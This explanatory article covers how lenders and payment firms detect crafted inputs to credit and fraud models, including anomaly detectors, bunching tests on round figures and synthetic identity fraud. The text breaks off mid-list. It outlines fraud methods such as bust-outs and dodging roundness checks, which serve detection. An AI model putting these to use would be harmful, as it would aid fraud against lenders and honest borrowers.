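# Detecting adversarial inputs to credit and fraud models

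## How credit and fraud models are fed, and how crafted inputs are screened

Lenders and payment companies use statistical models to decide which loan applications to approve and which payments to let through. A model takes a list of values describing one application or payment and returns a score that estimates how likely the loan is to go unpaid or the payment is to be fraudulent. The company accepts or rejects it depending on which side of a cut-off the score falls. Many of these models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the values.

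A crafted input, also called an adversarial input, is an application or transaction whose values someone chose to get a favorable decision from a model rather than to report the truth. Evasion means getting a model already in use to classify such an input as legitimate. Crafted inputs are one part of a larger fraud problem. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that worldwide losses from payment fraud rose from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020.

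Companies can screen for crafted inputs in two ways. Input validation checks that a value is allowed, that it agrees with the other values, and that an outside record confirms it. An anomaly detector scores how far an input lies from earlier data and doesn't need labeled examples of attacks. How much either method can catch depends on where the model's inputs come from.

### From submission to decision

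A hypothetical applicant asks an online lender for 12,000 euros. The applicant enters the amount, the purpose of the loan, a yearly income of 38,000 euros, an employer and a date of birth. These are raw features, meaning values that come directly from one submission, and the lender has not yet verified most of them.

The lender looks up other values itself. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, supplies the applicant's open accounts, their ages, current debts and any missed payments. The lender's own database shows how many applications the customer has made in the past month. Such a count is an aggregated feature, which is a value computed from the history of a customer, card or merchant. Some values combine looked-up data with the applicant's own entries. For example, the debt-to-income ratio divides debts from the bureau's file by the income the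 applicant typed in, so a false income distorts the ratio even when the debts are accurate.

The model scores the whole list. If the score clears the cut-off, the lender pays out, perhaps after asking for payslips. Some lenders send borderline cases to a human underwriter.

A card payment involves far fewer statements from the buyer, who declares no income or occupation. The raw features include the amount, time and merchant. Much of the remaining information comes from history, such as what the card usually spends, how often it has been used today, and how much fraud has recently occurred at the merchant's terminal. The same 400-euro purchase can therefore pass on one card and fail on another. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a fraudster usually cannot see or control values such as the terminal's recent fraud count. After approval, human investigators may still examine a suspicious payment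 and block the card.

A dishonest applicant can set a raw, self-reported value to anything, but a card thief can change an aggregated feature only by making more payments, each of which may attract attention.

### What counts as a crafted input

The standard mathematical definition comes from image recognition. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, state it as follows. Given a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, an adversarial example $x^{adv}$ satisfies

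$$\lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x^{adv}) \ne y.$$

By this definition, the altered input stays within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original, and the model gets it wrong. For a photograph, a small distance means that a person would not notice the change. Distance is much less meaningful for a loan application. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but describes a different borrower, whom the lender may rightly refuse. In the review's example, by contrast, a fraudulent payment escapes detection because its amount is 101 euros instead of 100. A definition based on purpose therefore suits credit and payments better than one based on distance.

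Crafted inputs come in three kinds. The simplest is a false statement, such as a reported income of 46,000 euros from someone who earns 38,000. The second is a purchased attribute, a value that is in the records only because someone paid to put it there. For example, a person with no credit history might buy a place on a stranger's old, well-managed account. The third is a value optimized against the model, which someone finds by adjusting an input and testing it until the decision changes.

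These kinds of crafted input overlap, since an optimized income is usually also a false one, but distinguishing them is useful because each is open to a different check. A payroll record can expose a false income. Checking a purchased attribute against the credit bureau's file doesn't help, because the file will confirm it. An optimized value may pass every check on the final application, but the earlier attempts used to find it leave evidence.

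### Layers of input validation

Validation normally starts with checks on type and range. Age must be a whole number between, say, 0 and 120, an employment category must come from a fixed list, and a payment cannot have a negative amount. These checks take almost no computing time and catch typing errors and careless attacks.

The next checks test whether fields are consistent with each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues give two examples from lending: total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and the loan should not exceed a certain percentage of income. A record that breaks the first rule must contain an error, but an honest applicant can break the second, which is a business rule, by asking for too much. Even when no fixed rule is broken, a slightly higher income may be possible in itself but look odd next to the stated job and expenses.

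Passing the checks in both layers shows only that a record could be true, because an attacker who knows the rules can obey them. Some published attack methods already do this automatically, rounding values and recomputing totals so that the altered record stays valid.

Lenders can also check an applicant's statement against an independent record, such as a tax return, an employer's payroll, or a bank statement that comes straight from the bank. Knowing about the check does not help an applicant make a false income match the payroll. The applicant must corrupt the record, forge a document, or move the lie to a field that nobody verifies. Verification adds delay and expense, and it also burdens honest people whose records are thin, such as the newly self-employed. Lenders therefore tend to verify only some fields and some applicants, and a fraudster can exploit the pattern of what they leave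 unverified.

### How an isolation forest scores a record

Anomaly detectors need no list of rules and no confirmed cases of fraud. They assume that anomalies are few and different from normal data, as Liu (2017) states in *Anomaly detection using isolation*. Liu is also the first author of the isolation forest, one of the most popular detectors of this type. It counts the random cuts needed to separate a record from the others.

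Training starts with a random subsample of past records. The original version used 256 records, according to *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020). The algorithm picks a random field, such as income, and splits the records at a random value between the lowest and highest in the subsample. It then splits each part the same way, picking a new field and value each time, until every record is separated from the others. Splitting also stops if the remaining records are identical or the tree reaches a maximum depth, according to *RIFT* (2026), which describes a newer detector of the same family. These splits form one tree, and the algorithm builds many, each from a fresh subsample.

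To score a new application, the detector runs it down every tree and counts the cuts along its path. Among incomes of 20,000 to 80,000 euros, an income of 900,000 will tend to end up alone after very few. An applicant in the thick of the data takes many more. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the formula that turns the counts into a score:

$$s(x,n) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

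$E(h(x))$ is the average number of cuts over all trees, and $n$ is the size of the subsample. The baseline $c(n)$ is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree of that size, and $H(i)$ is approximately $\ln(i) + 0.577$. For 256 records, $c(n)$ is about 10.24. If the trees grow without a depth limit, a record that averages 4 cuts scores 0.76, one that averages 10.24 scores 0.5, and one that averages 14 scores 0.39. Scores close to 1 suggest an anomaly, and scores below 0.5 suggest an ordinary record.

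A forest that cuts one field at a time can miss unusual combinations of common values. Hariri and colleagues trained one on two separate clusters of points, centered at (0, 10) and (10, 0). It correctly gave low anomaly scores around both clusters, but also near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were hardly any points. Their remedy is to allow slanted cuts that combine several fields. In lending, suppose a customer base consists of young people with small loans and older people with large ones. A standard forest may well rate a very young applicant asking for a very large loan as normal.

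### How the local outlier factor scores a record

The local outlier factor, or LOF, compares a record with its nearest neighbors rather than with the data as a whole. *LOF*, a 2000 conference paper by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, motivates the method with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. A global distance rule that flags the stray point may also have to flag the points in the loose cluster, because they lie just as far from one another. Similarly, a gap of a few thousand euros between borrowers may be strange among public employees on a fixed pay scale but ordinary among freelancers.

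In a small example, past applicants had incomes of 40, 41, 42 and 43 thousand euros, a new applicant states 50 thousand, and the detector uses each record's two nearest neighbors.

1. For each record, find its k-distance, the distance to its second-nearest neighbor. For the income of 42 this is 1, and for 43 it is 2.
2. Find the reachability distance from the new record to each of its neighbors. This is the actual distance or the neighbor's own k-distance, whichever is larger. From 50 to 43 it is 7, and from 50 to 42 it is 8. Using the larger figure smooths out chance differences between points that lie very close together.
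3. Average these distances and take the inverse, which gives the local reachability density. For the new record it is 1/7.5. The same arithmetic gives 1/1.5 for each of the two neighbors.
4. Divide the neighbors' average density by the record's own. The result is 7.5/1.5, a LOF of 5.

The income of 42, scored the same way, has a LOF of exactly 1. Real detectors use more neighbors and several fields, which they first put on a common scale. *DCFO* (2025), which presents a method for explaining LOF's results, attributes an alarm threshold of 1.5 to the original LOF paper.

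Breunig and colleagues also prove a bound on the LOF of records deep inside a cluster, meaning those whose neighbors, and whose neighbors' neighbors, all belong to the cluster. If the largest reachability distance in the cluster exceeds the smallest by a fraction $\epsilon$, the LOF of such a record must lie between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$. With distances that vary by 10%, the LOF is between 0.91 and 1.1, too close to 1 to trigger an alarm. Honest applicants deep inside a cluster are therefore not flagged, but neither is a crafted application that an attacker manages to place among them.

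### Three senses of "unusually clean"

Many crafted inputs are suspicious because they are unusually clean, though people often expect them to look odd. The term "crafted input" covers three different things.

One possible sign of a crafted input is a value that is rounded or just within a limit, such as an income of exactly 50,000 euros or a debt-to-income ratio slightly below the lender's maximum. A single case does not prove manipulation, because honest people also round their incomes and some ratios will naturally fall just below any limit. An excess of such values across many applications is stronger evidence.

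A record can also be clean because it lacks the blemishes that real credit files tend to pick up, such as an old address, a late phone bill or a forgotten card. A synthetic identity, an invented person whom a fraudster assembles from real and false data to obtain credit, may have none of these.

Lastly, a record may look too good. Every value that matters to the score favors approval, with none of the usual trade-offs, such as a good salary in a job that started last month. This is nearly the reverse of threshold-hugging, since the score is well past the cut-off rather than just past it.

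An outlier detector can miss all three. With rounding, for example, hundreds of applicants may state an income of exactly 50,000 euros. If the detector scores income alone, no cut can separate these records from each other, so an isolation forest gives them long paths and low anomaly scores. In LOF, when a record has enough exact duplicates, the distances to its neighbors are all zero and its density becomes infinite. Breunig and colleagues assume that there are no duplicates, and suggest counting only neighbors at distinct positions as a fix. Both methods flag records in sparse regions, but the identical incomes form the densest region in the data.

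The blemish-free record escapes detection because "no late payments" and "no disputed bills" are the most common entries in their fields. So many common entries rarely occur together over a long credit life, but a detector that splits on one field at a time picks up little of that rarity. The comfortable record is even harder to detect because it lies among good customers, where the bound on LOF applies directly. Submitting many similar crafted applications also helps the attacker, since they can form a dense cluster of their own.

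These gaps follow from the design of the detectors, and experiments on tree ensembles have also found that outlier detectors are weak against crafted inputs. Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel separate density estimation from the decision about what counts as an outlier, which lets them adapt the method to find unusual local concentrations as well as isolated points. For round incomes, that would mean checking whether many more applicants report an income of 50,000 than the counts at 49,000 and 51,000 would suggest.

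### How many alarms are right

At a given alarm threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of crafted inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither means much without the other. ROC AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random crafted input as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

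None of these measures accounts for how rare crafted inputs are, though that rarity largely determines how investigators spend their time. A hypothetical payment company handles one million payments, of which 0.2% are crafted. Its detector catches 90% of the crafted payments and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Payments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
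| Legitimate | 998,000 | 9,980 | 988,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,780 | 988,220 |

Of the 11,780 alarms, 1,800 are correct, or about 15%. Even if the detector caught every crafted payment, that share would rise only to just under 17%. For half the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.18%. At five minutes per alarm, investigators would need about 980 hours to check them all.

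Measured results show the same effect. *SilIF* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports results for a standard isolation forest on two sets of payments. Its ROC AUC was 0.72 on about 590,000 real transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and 0.74 on 1.85 million synthetic ones, 0.52% of them fraudulent. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of alarms that are right as the threshold moves, was 0.126 on the real payments but only 0.014 on the synthetic ones. Flagging at random would score about the same as the fraud rate, so the forest beat chance by a factor of between two and four on both sets. The data sets differ in more than their fraud rates, and their labels cover fraud in general rather than crafted inputs, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to how the method would fare against someone trying to avoid it.

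Gopalakrishnan describes such detectors as a first line of defense and a complement to models that learn from labeled fraud. Lunghi and colleagues observe that fraud detection relies mainly on models trained with labels, because methods without labels struggle to cover everything that legitimate customers do. Honest customers often behave unusually, and each instance can trigger a false alarm.

### What the attacker knows

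All the rates above apply only if the crafted inputs don't change in response to the detector. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the detector works and chooses inputs that get past both it and the model. A detection rate measured without such an attacker is closer to a best case, and researchers have broken many promising detectors by designing attacks with the detector in mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues include "defense awareness" among eight practical considerations for judging an attack. By this they mean that an attack should be tested on both defended and undefended models and adapted to the specific defense.

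How far an attacker can adapt depends on how much they know about the model, which researchers sort into levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its internal parameters and training data. Few outsiders have this, but it is a useful worst case. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the model, perhaps which features it uses. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. A rating or probability reveals more than a bare yes or no, because it shows whether the last change brought the attacker closer to the result they want.

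A black-box attacker can also build a surrogate model, a copy of the target, and test inputs on it before submitting any. This works to the extent that inputs that fool the copy also fool the original. Much of the search then happens where the lender cannot observe it. Mimicry is a simpler method, in which attackers imitate the statistical pattern of legitimate inputs. They can do this better the more they know about which features the company tracks.

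The terms "black-box" and "white-box" are used loosely. Lunghi and colleagues summarize earlier work on bank fraud by Carminati and colleagues in which the "black-box" attacker knows nothing about the detection system but does know the card's past transactions and has a data set similar to the bank's. An attacker may also know the model thoroughly but know nothing about the detector used alongside it, or the reverse. A claim that a detector withstands "white-box" attacks is therefore hard to judge without knowing which of the two the attacker could see.

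Fraudsters also have difficulty learning how a payment fraud model behaves. Each trial needs a stolen or cloned card. An approved payment may still lead to a block after investigators review it, so the fraudster can't rely on the approval. Each card has its own history, so results from one are a poor guide to the next, and the company may retrain the model in the meantime. Lunghi and colleagues note that an unlimited supply of cards would reduce most of these obstacles. No fraudster has an unlimited supply, and they leave open how many cards would pose a realistic threat.

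## Round numbers just above a threshold in mortgage applications

A mortgage applicant can overstate savings with little knowledge of the lender's model, because savings are often a raw, self-reported feature. People who make up a figure may well pick a round one, which can leave a visible pattern across thousands of applications. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, looked for this pattern in the personal assets that residential mortgage borrowers reported and compared it with how they repaid.

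### Borrowers just above a round number

Significantly more of these borrowers reported assets just above a round-number threshold than just below it. Lenders see assets, such as savings and investments, as a cushion against a lost job or a large repair. About as many people should own $50,500 as $49,500, for example, so a surplus just above a threshold suggests that some borrowers raised their reported figures to cross it.

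Garmaise found that borrowers just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely than those just below it to become delinquent, meaning that they fell behind on their payments. The average delinquency rate was 20%. Among applicants whose assets nobody had verified, the gap was more than 40 points. Borrowers on either side of a threshold claim almost the same wealth, so the difference in claimed wealth can't explain much of the difference in repayment.

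These gaps are surprisingly large, because many of the people just above a threshold must have told the truth. If truthful borrowers on both sides of the threshold fell behind at the 20% average rate and every misreporter fell behind, misreporters would have to make up about 31% of the borrowers just above it to produce a gap of 25 points, and half to produce a gap of 40 points. If some misreporters repaid on time, the shares would have to be higher. Either misreporting near thresholds was very common, or the people who stated such sums also differed from their neighbors in other ways, perhaps by tracking their money less closely. Misreporting was most frequent in areas with low financial literacy or low social capital (roughly, trust and ties within a community), which fits both explanations but doesn't suggest that misreporters had studied a lender's model.

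Garmaise also added behavioral cues, including threshold effects, to a risk assessment model. The model got better at uncovering delinquencies, but it also mislabeled some safe loans. In the headline figures, 20% of borrowers just below a threshold fall behind, compared with about 45% of those just above it, so about 55 of every 100 in the higher group still pay on time. A lender that rejected that whole group would turn away more good borrowers than bad ones. Asking all 100 for a bank statement would do much less harm.

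### How a bunching test works

Economists call a pile-up of values at a threshold "bunching." A bunching test compares the number of applications near the threshold with the number expected if nobody had reacted to it. The table below shows invented counts for a lender whose applicants state their assets in dollars.

| Stated assets | Files observed | Files expected |
|---|---|---|
| 46,000–46,999 | 214 | 212 |
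| 47,000–47,999 | 205 | 208 |
| 48,000–48,999 | 205 | 204 |
| 49,000–49,999 | 160 | 200 |
| 50,000–50,999 | 296 | 196 |
| 51,000–51,999 | 190 | 192 |
| 52,000–52,999 | 191 | 188 |
| 53,000–53,999 | 183 | 184 |

To fill in the last column, the analyst sets aside the two rows that touch the threshold and fits a smooth curve, in this case a straight line, to the rest. Extending the line across the gap gives 200 files just below $50,000 and 196 just above. The lender has 296 files just above, an excess of 100. Chance would typically move a count of this size by about 14, so it is not a plausible explanation for the excess. The row just below the threshold is 40 files short. The other 60 extra files presumably came from lower amounts, spread over so many rows that no single shortfall stands out.

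Dividing the excess by the observed count gives each file a probability of 100/296, or about 34%, of being part of the excess. The probability is the same for all 296 files because the counts don't distinguish the excess files from the rest.

Even this is only the probability that something moved the figure to the threshold, which could be honest rounding. An applicant with $51,200 may write $50,000 and gain nothing by it. A lender can allow for this by looking at files in which it has confirmed that the stated figure is roughly right. Suppose those files also bunch at $50,000, with 30% more than the expected count. Rounding at the same rate would account for about 59 of the 100 extra files described above, leaving 41 and lowering the probability of a misstatement to 14%. The true probability may be lower still, since applicants who expect a check probably round less.

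The result also depends on the analyst's choices, such as how wide to make the rows and how many to set aside. A very flexible curve can bend upward to follow the pile-up and hide it.

### Rounded incomes in peer-to-peer loans

Eid, Maltby and Talavera (2016), in *Income Rounding and Loan Performance in the Peer-to-Peer Market*, adapted Garmaise's approach to the yearly incomes that borrowers reported to LendingClub, a US website that matched borrowers with investors. Their data cover about 673,000 loans made between 2008 and 2015. Around half of the borrowers stated an income in exact multiples of $5,000. They counted any such multiple as rounded, so they didn't compare incomes just above a threshold with incomes just below it.

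Borrowers with rounded incomes were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to fall behind for the first time, compared with an average rate of around 7%, after adjusting for credit score, debts and other characteristics. Among loans that had already ended in repayment or a write-off, the gap was 1.2 points. These estimates use only about 326,000 of the loans, probably because the adjustment includes months since the borrower's last delinquency, which is recorded only for people who have had one. The results may therefore not hold for borrowers with no past delinquencies.

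We would expect an effect this small from a habit that half of all borrowers share. If 2 of every 100 borrowers who round had lied about their income and were 20 percentage points more likely to fall behind, while the other 98 were no different from anyone else, the gap would be 0.4 percentage points. A gap of that size would be of little use to a lender assessing a single application.

The link between rounding and delinquency also varied between groups. Rounders were about 1 point more likely to fall behind among renters and 1.3 points more likely in the lowest of three credit-score groups, but there was no measurable difference among homeowners. In the highest credit-score group, rounders were almost 4 points less likely to fall behind. Eid and colleagues distinguish "opportunists," who round up to look better to lenders, from "recallers," who don't remember the exact number. But they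 assigned borrowers to these types by housing status and credit score, without direct evidence of intent. Irregular pay might lead some renters both to round, because they don't know what they will earn, and to fall behind.

LendingClub did not charge rounders more for any added risk they posed. Rounders paid about 0.2 percentage points less interest than other borrowers and received loans about 8% larger.

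### Separating false figures from honest rounding

A better way to interpret round numbers is to check whether they coincide with other signs of trouble. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2021) does this for the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), through which the US government supported businesses during the pandemic. A business could generally borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, so a loan that is a multiple of $1,250 implies a payroll that is a multiple of $500. Such loans are a little suspicious because real payrolls include insurance and retirement contributions and rarely come to a round sum.

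Among loans to registered types of business, such as corporations, 10.5% of those from FinTech lenders (mostly online firms) fell on such a multiple, compared with 7.6% of those from traditional banks. If loan amounts were spread evenly over every dollar, the share would be below 0.1%, so customers of both kinds of lender rounded a lot. The researchers also looked at four warning signs unrelated to roundness, including a company that does not appear properly in the state business registry and several loans to one residential address. If borrowers had only been rounding well-documented figures, these signs should have been no more common at round amounts than at others.

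At FinTech lenders, all four warning signs were more common in loans for round amounts. Registry problems, for example, were 1.23 percentage points more frequent. At traditional banks the connection was weak or absent, so a round amount was nearly worthless as a signal there. Griffin and colleagues suggest that many FinTech lenders had fewer established relationships with their borrowers and lighter compliance procedures. These numbers come from a 2021 draft. In the 2023 journal version, they again report that the warning signs are concentrated in certain FinTech lenders, and they check the signs against seven additional measures.

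The program also had a real threshold. It counted no more than $100,000 in wages per employee, so a borrower inventing a payroll had reason to claim that amount. FinTech loans to businesses clustered at and slightly under $100,000 of pay per employee, and the share with registry problems rose from 1.5% at $30,000 to 7% at $100,000. Above the limit, the share dropped sharply. A business could exceed the limit only by adding up its insurance, retirement and tax costs, which someone with a fictitious payroll might not bother to do. The suspicious side of a threshold depends on what the applicant gains, so it is the lower side here but the upper side for mortgage assets.

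Round loan amounts can also indicate lower risk. In the January 2026 version of *The Luxury of Rounding*, Hu and Kraft report that borrowers on a large online platform who asked for non-round amounts defaulted 1.76 percentage points more often than those who asked for round ones. They suggest that people with little money to spare have good reason to work out exactly how much they need, while people with more slack can afford to ask for a round sum. They support this explanation with evidence from a policy change that affected borrowers' finances and from an experiment.

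This doesn't contradict Garmaise, because a requested loan amount is a choice and can't be false the way a stated bank balance can. But it does show that round numbers don't always mean risk, so a lender has to establish the direction of the effect separately for each field.

### Digit tests and other places where the method fails

Auditors sometimes use a different test of whether numbers look natural. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many large collections of figures. The expected share for digit $d$ is

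$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right),$$

so about 30% of the numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A large departure from these shares can be a sign of manipulation. *Data science for assessing possible tax income manipulation* (2017), which applied the law to income tax totals for Italian cities, cites earlier advice that it works best on large data sets that combine several distributions and have a long tail of high values.

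Benford's law fits applicants' incomes poorly because most incomes lie in a narrow range. In the LendingClub data, the middle half ran from $45,000 to $90,000, so at least half of all incomes began with a digit from 4 to 9, whereas Benford's law predicts 40%. A group of honest borrowers would therefore look suspicious. Loan amounts also fit poorly because lenders set minimums and maximums.

Penikas (2023) compared the default rates of online loan portfolios from different countries with how closely the portfolios followed Benford's law. Default rates seemed to be highest in portfolios at an intermediate distance from the law, so a lender could not use that distance as a simple alarm. A digit test also cannot help with one application, because a single income has only one first digit.

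Bunching tests need many files, so a small lender may never see a clear excess. They are also less useful for salaries than for bank balances, because an employment contract may specify exactly $60,000 a year, while a savings account rarely contains exactly $50,000. Some bunching reflects the lender's own terms. If loans above a certain size require collateral, many borrowers will ask for the largest amount that doesn't, without misstating anything.

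### What verification changes

Garmaise's larger gap for unverified assets suggests that borrowers exaggerate more when nobody checks. Part of the difference could also come from how lenders decide whom to check, if the applicants they did not ask for documents were already riskier.

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, found the same ambiguity in mortgages from a major US bank between 2004 and 2008. Loans that required little documentation, which people in the industry called "liar's loans," went delinquent more often than fully documented ones. The difference was due to characteristics that did not appear in the bank's data. Jiang and colleagues estimate that about half of the difference was potentially the result of falsified income, so low-documentation borrowers were also riskier for other reasons.

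"Verified" can cover quite different checks. When LendingClub verified an income, it accepted a stated figure within 10% of the actual one, so a borrower who earned $46,000 could state $50,000 and pass. In other cases the company confirmed only the borrower's employment, and some loans went out with no income check at all. Documents from the applicant also offer limited protection. *Fraudulent loans and the United States paycheck protection program* (Bailey, Brody and Sokolowski, 2022) found that most of the PPP fraud cases it examined involved falsified tax data.

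Misstated income is still a problem for mortgage lenders. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, reviews a random sample of the loans it acquires. Its *Understand Top Defects to Help Strengthen Loan Quality* (2026) ranks misrepresented income second among significant defects in loans acquired in the second half of 2025, behind false claims that the borrower would live in the property. Insufficient assets to complete the purchase ranks tenth. The ranking does not include rates, so it is not clear how common any of these defects are.

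### Once borrowers know about the cue

An applicant only needs to know that the lender looks for round numbers to defeat a roundness check. A false figure that isn't round passes the check and is just as easy to write down.

Misstatements can escape this test completely if applicants avoid round numbers. At the invented lender above, 41 of the 100 extra files were misstatements. If those 41 applicants had chosen uneven figures spread between $50,000 and $60,000, each row of the table would have gained about four files, well within the normal variation of 14. The 59 applicants who honestly rounded to $50,000 would still trigger the test, so all of its alarms would be false.

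Not everyone will adapt. Most people apply for only a few mortgages in their lives, so they have little chance to learn what lenders look for. A broker or an organized group that submits many applications can learn it once and use it every time, or resubmit with altered figures. But even applicants who may have been organized haven't always varied their numbers, since people have little reason to when nobody seems to be checking. Griffin and colleagues found that one online lender made 4,388 initial PPP loans to insurance agencies in Cook County, Illinois, where the census had counted 2,207 such agencies. Of those loans, 3,328 were for exactly $20,000.

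Comparing stated incomes with outside records can catch false figures that aren't round. Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion*, subtracted the growth in incomes reported to the tax authority from the growth in incomes on mortgage applications in each US zip code from 2002 to 2005. The gap was largest in zip codes with low incomes and low credit scores. Basiri and Mahmoudi (2020), in *Possible income misstatement on mortgage loan applications*, built a similar measure for first-time buyers in Canada from 2004 to 2014. Both measures describe groups, not individual applicants, and a gap can also appear without any misstatement if the incomes of people buying homes in an area are growing faster than their neighbors' incomes.

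Matching records person by person is more precise, and it also works for statements that contain no number. In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023) studied borrowers who claimed they would live in the home they were buying, which usually gets a lower interest rate than an investor would pay. The researchers linked mortgages to credit files and classified a borrower as a fraudulent investor if the person's address had not changed a year after the purchase and the file showed more than one main mortgage. These borrowers defaulted at a 75% higher rate than similar investors who had declared themselves. The researchers estimate that fraudulent investors made up as much as 6.8% of borrowers in early 2006 and 2–3% in the years after the housing bubble, up to 2017. But the check requires a year of data after the purchase, so a lender can use it to audit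 a loan but not to decide whether to make it.

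## Fabricated identities and borrowed credit histories

Comparing an application with an outside record exposes a lie only if the applicant did not influence the record. A synthetic identity, or invented person, often has a genuine file at a credit bureau, and the file agrees with the application because the same fraudster supplied the information for both. Detectors therefore look for information missing from the file and for links between people who claim no connection to each other. Real borrowers who pay to share a stranger's credit history pose a related problem.

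### How an invented person gets a credit file

In the United States, a synthetic identity usually includes a Social Security number, which lenders use to tell people apart. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how a fraudster builds credit with one. The fraudster attaches the number to a made-up name and applies for credit. The lender asks a credit bureau about the applicant, and the bureau opens a new profile. The profile remains even if the lender refuses the application, so later lenders find a file, and eventually one of them approves. The fraudster makes small purchases and repays them for months or years until the credit limits are high, then spends up to the limits and vanishes, which lenders call a "bust-out."

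Such an applicant can pass every basic layer of input validation. Lenders lost one useful consistency check in 2011, when the government began assigning Social Security numbers at random. Until then, the first three digits showed where the number had been issued, and the other digits followed a predictable order. A better check is to ask the Social Security Administration whether the name, number and birth date match, which would expose a made-up name on a child's number. In 2019 this required written consent and usually took several days, though the agency planned to pilot an electronic version in June 2020.

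Patient repayment also misleads models that predict default. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus in the US, sells a score that estimates how likely a consumer's identity is to be synthetic. Its *How to Tell Which Customers You Can Trust* compares consumers with high scores to everyone else. The table shows the share of each group that fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

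| Credit tier | Flagged as synthetic | Not flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 32.1% | 29.2% | 1.1 |
| Near prime | 17.4% | 17.2% | 1.0 |
| Prime | 11.7% | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| Prime plus | 9.1% | 2.5% | 3.6 |
| Super prime | 7.5% | 0.6% | 12.5 |

The flag adds almost nothing to the credit score in the lower tiers but a lot in the top tier, because fraudsters have worked on those files longest. However, "synthetic" here means only that TransUnion's own detector gave the consumer a high score. More than 92% of the flagged super-prime consumers did not fall that far behind on payments. Some of them may have been fabricated identities that had not yet busted out, and others may have been real people.

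### What the files lack

Most adults leave records outside their credit files when they register cars, vote, buy homes or share addresses with relatives. An invented person tends to appear first in a credit bureau's data, without these other records. The Federal Reserve gives the example of a 40-year-old applicant whose credit file is only six months old.

TransUnion published an analysis of such gaps in September 2025. According to its release, which FF News ran as *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data*, 30–50% of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no vehicle registration. Identities with these gaps were up to seven times more likely to be synthetic. Missing voter registrations and property records were also warning signs, and none of the synthetic identities had an open bankruptcy. These are TransUnion's own figures, and the company sells a detector that uses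 such signals. Steve Yin, its head of fraud, cautions in the release that these traits alone can't confirm whether an identity is authentic.

The bankruptcy finding sounds like the strongest of these because it has no exceptions. Bayes' rule shows why it is actually the weakest. For a trait $t$, the odds that a file is synthetic ($S$) rather than legitimate ($L$) change as follows:

$$\frac{P(S \mid t)}{P(L \mid t)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(t \mid S)}{P(t \mid L)}$$

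The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how common the trait is among synthetic files and among legitimate ones. A trait that every synthetic file has is useless if nearly every legitimate file has it too.

The absence of an open bankruptcy is very weak evidence that an applicant is synthetic, because few real adults have one. US courts had 742,257 bankruptcy cases pending on June 30, 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Bankruptcy Courts—Bankruptcy Cases Commenced, Terminated and Pending* (2026). The country had about 258 million adults in 2020, so there was roughly one open case for every 350 adults. Some cases involve businesses and some cover a married couple, but clearly at least 99% of real adults have no open bankruptcy. If the share is 99.7%, and no synthetic identity has an open bankruptcy, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.997, or about 1.003. Seeing no open bankruptcy would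 then raise a lender's estimate of the chance that an applicant is synthetic from 1% to 1.003%.

An open bankruptcy is more informative than the absence of one. If TransUnion's finding holds generally, an applicant with an open bankruptcy is almost certainly a real person. But only about three applicants in a thousand have one, and a lender may not want to lend to them anyway.

For the missing relatives and vehicle, suppose that "up to seven times" means a likelihood ratio of 7. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which multiplying by 7 raises to 7 to 99, a probability of 7/106, or about 6.6%. Even at the top of TransUnion's range, more than 93 of every 100 applicants with these gaps would be real people.

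The true starting point may be lower than 1%. *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025?* (Custer, 2026) reports that SentiLink, a company that checks identities for lenders, estimated that 0.58% of more than 236 million applications to open accounts in late 2025 were synthetic. Starting from 0.58%, the same gaps raise the probability to only 3.9%.

Several gaps together should count for more than a single gap. Two signs with a ratio of 7 each would raise a 1% prior to 33% if they were independent, but gaps in public data are not. People who rent a city apartment often have neither a car nor a property record, and someone who has just moved to the country may lack every kind of record. Multiplying the ratios would therefore count the same circumstance several times.

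### Signs that appear across files

The Federal Reserve's 2019 list of common characteristics includes some that a lender can see in a single file:

- a credit file whose depth doesn't fit the customer's profile
- a Social Security number issued after 2011
- secured credit lines used to build credit
- an address near a large international airport or shipping area

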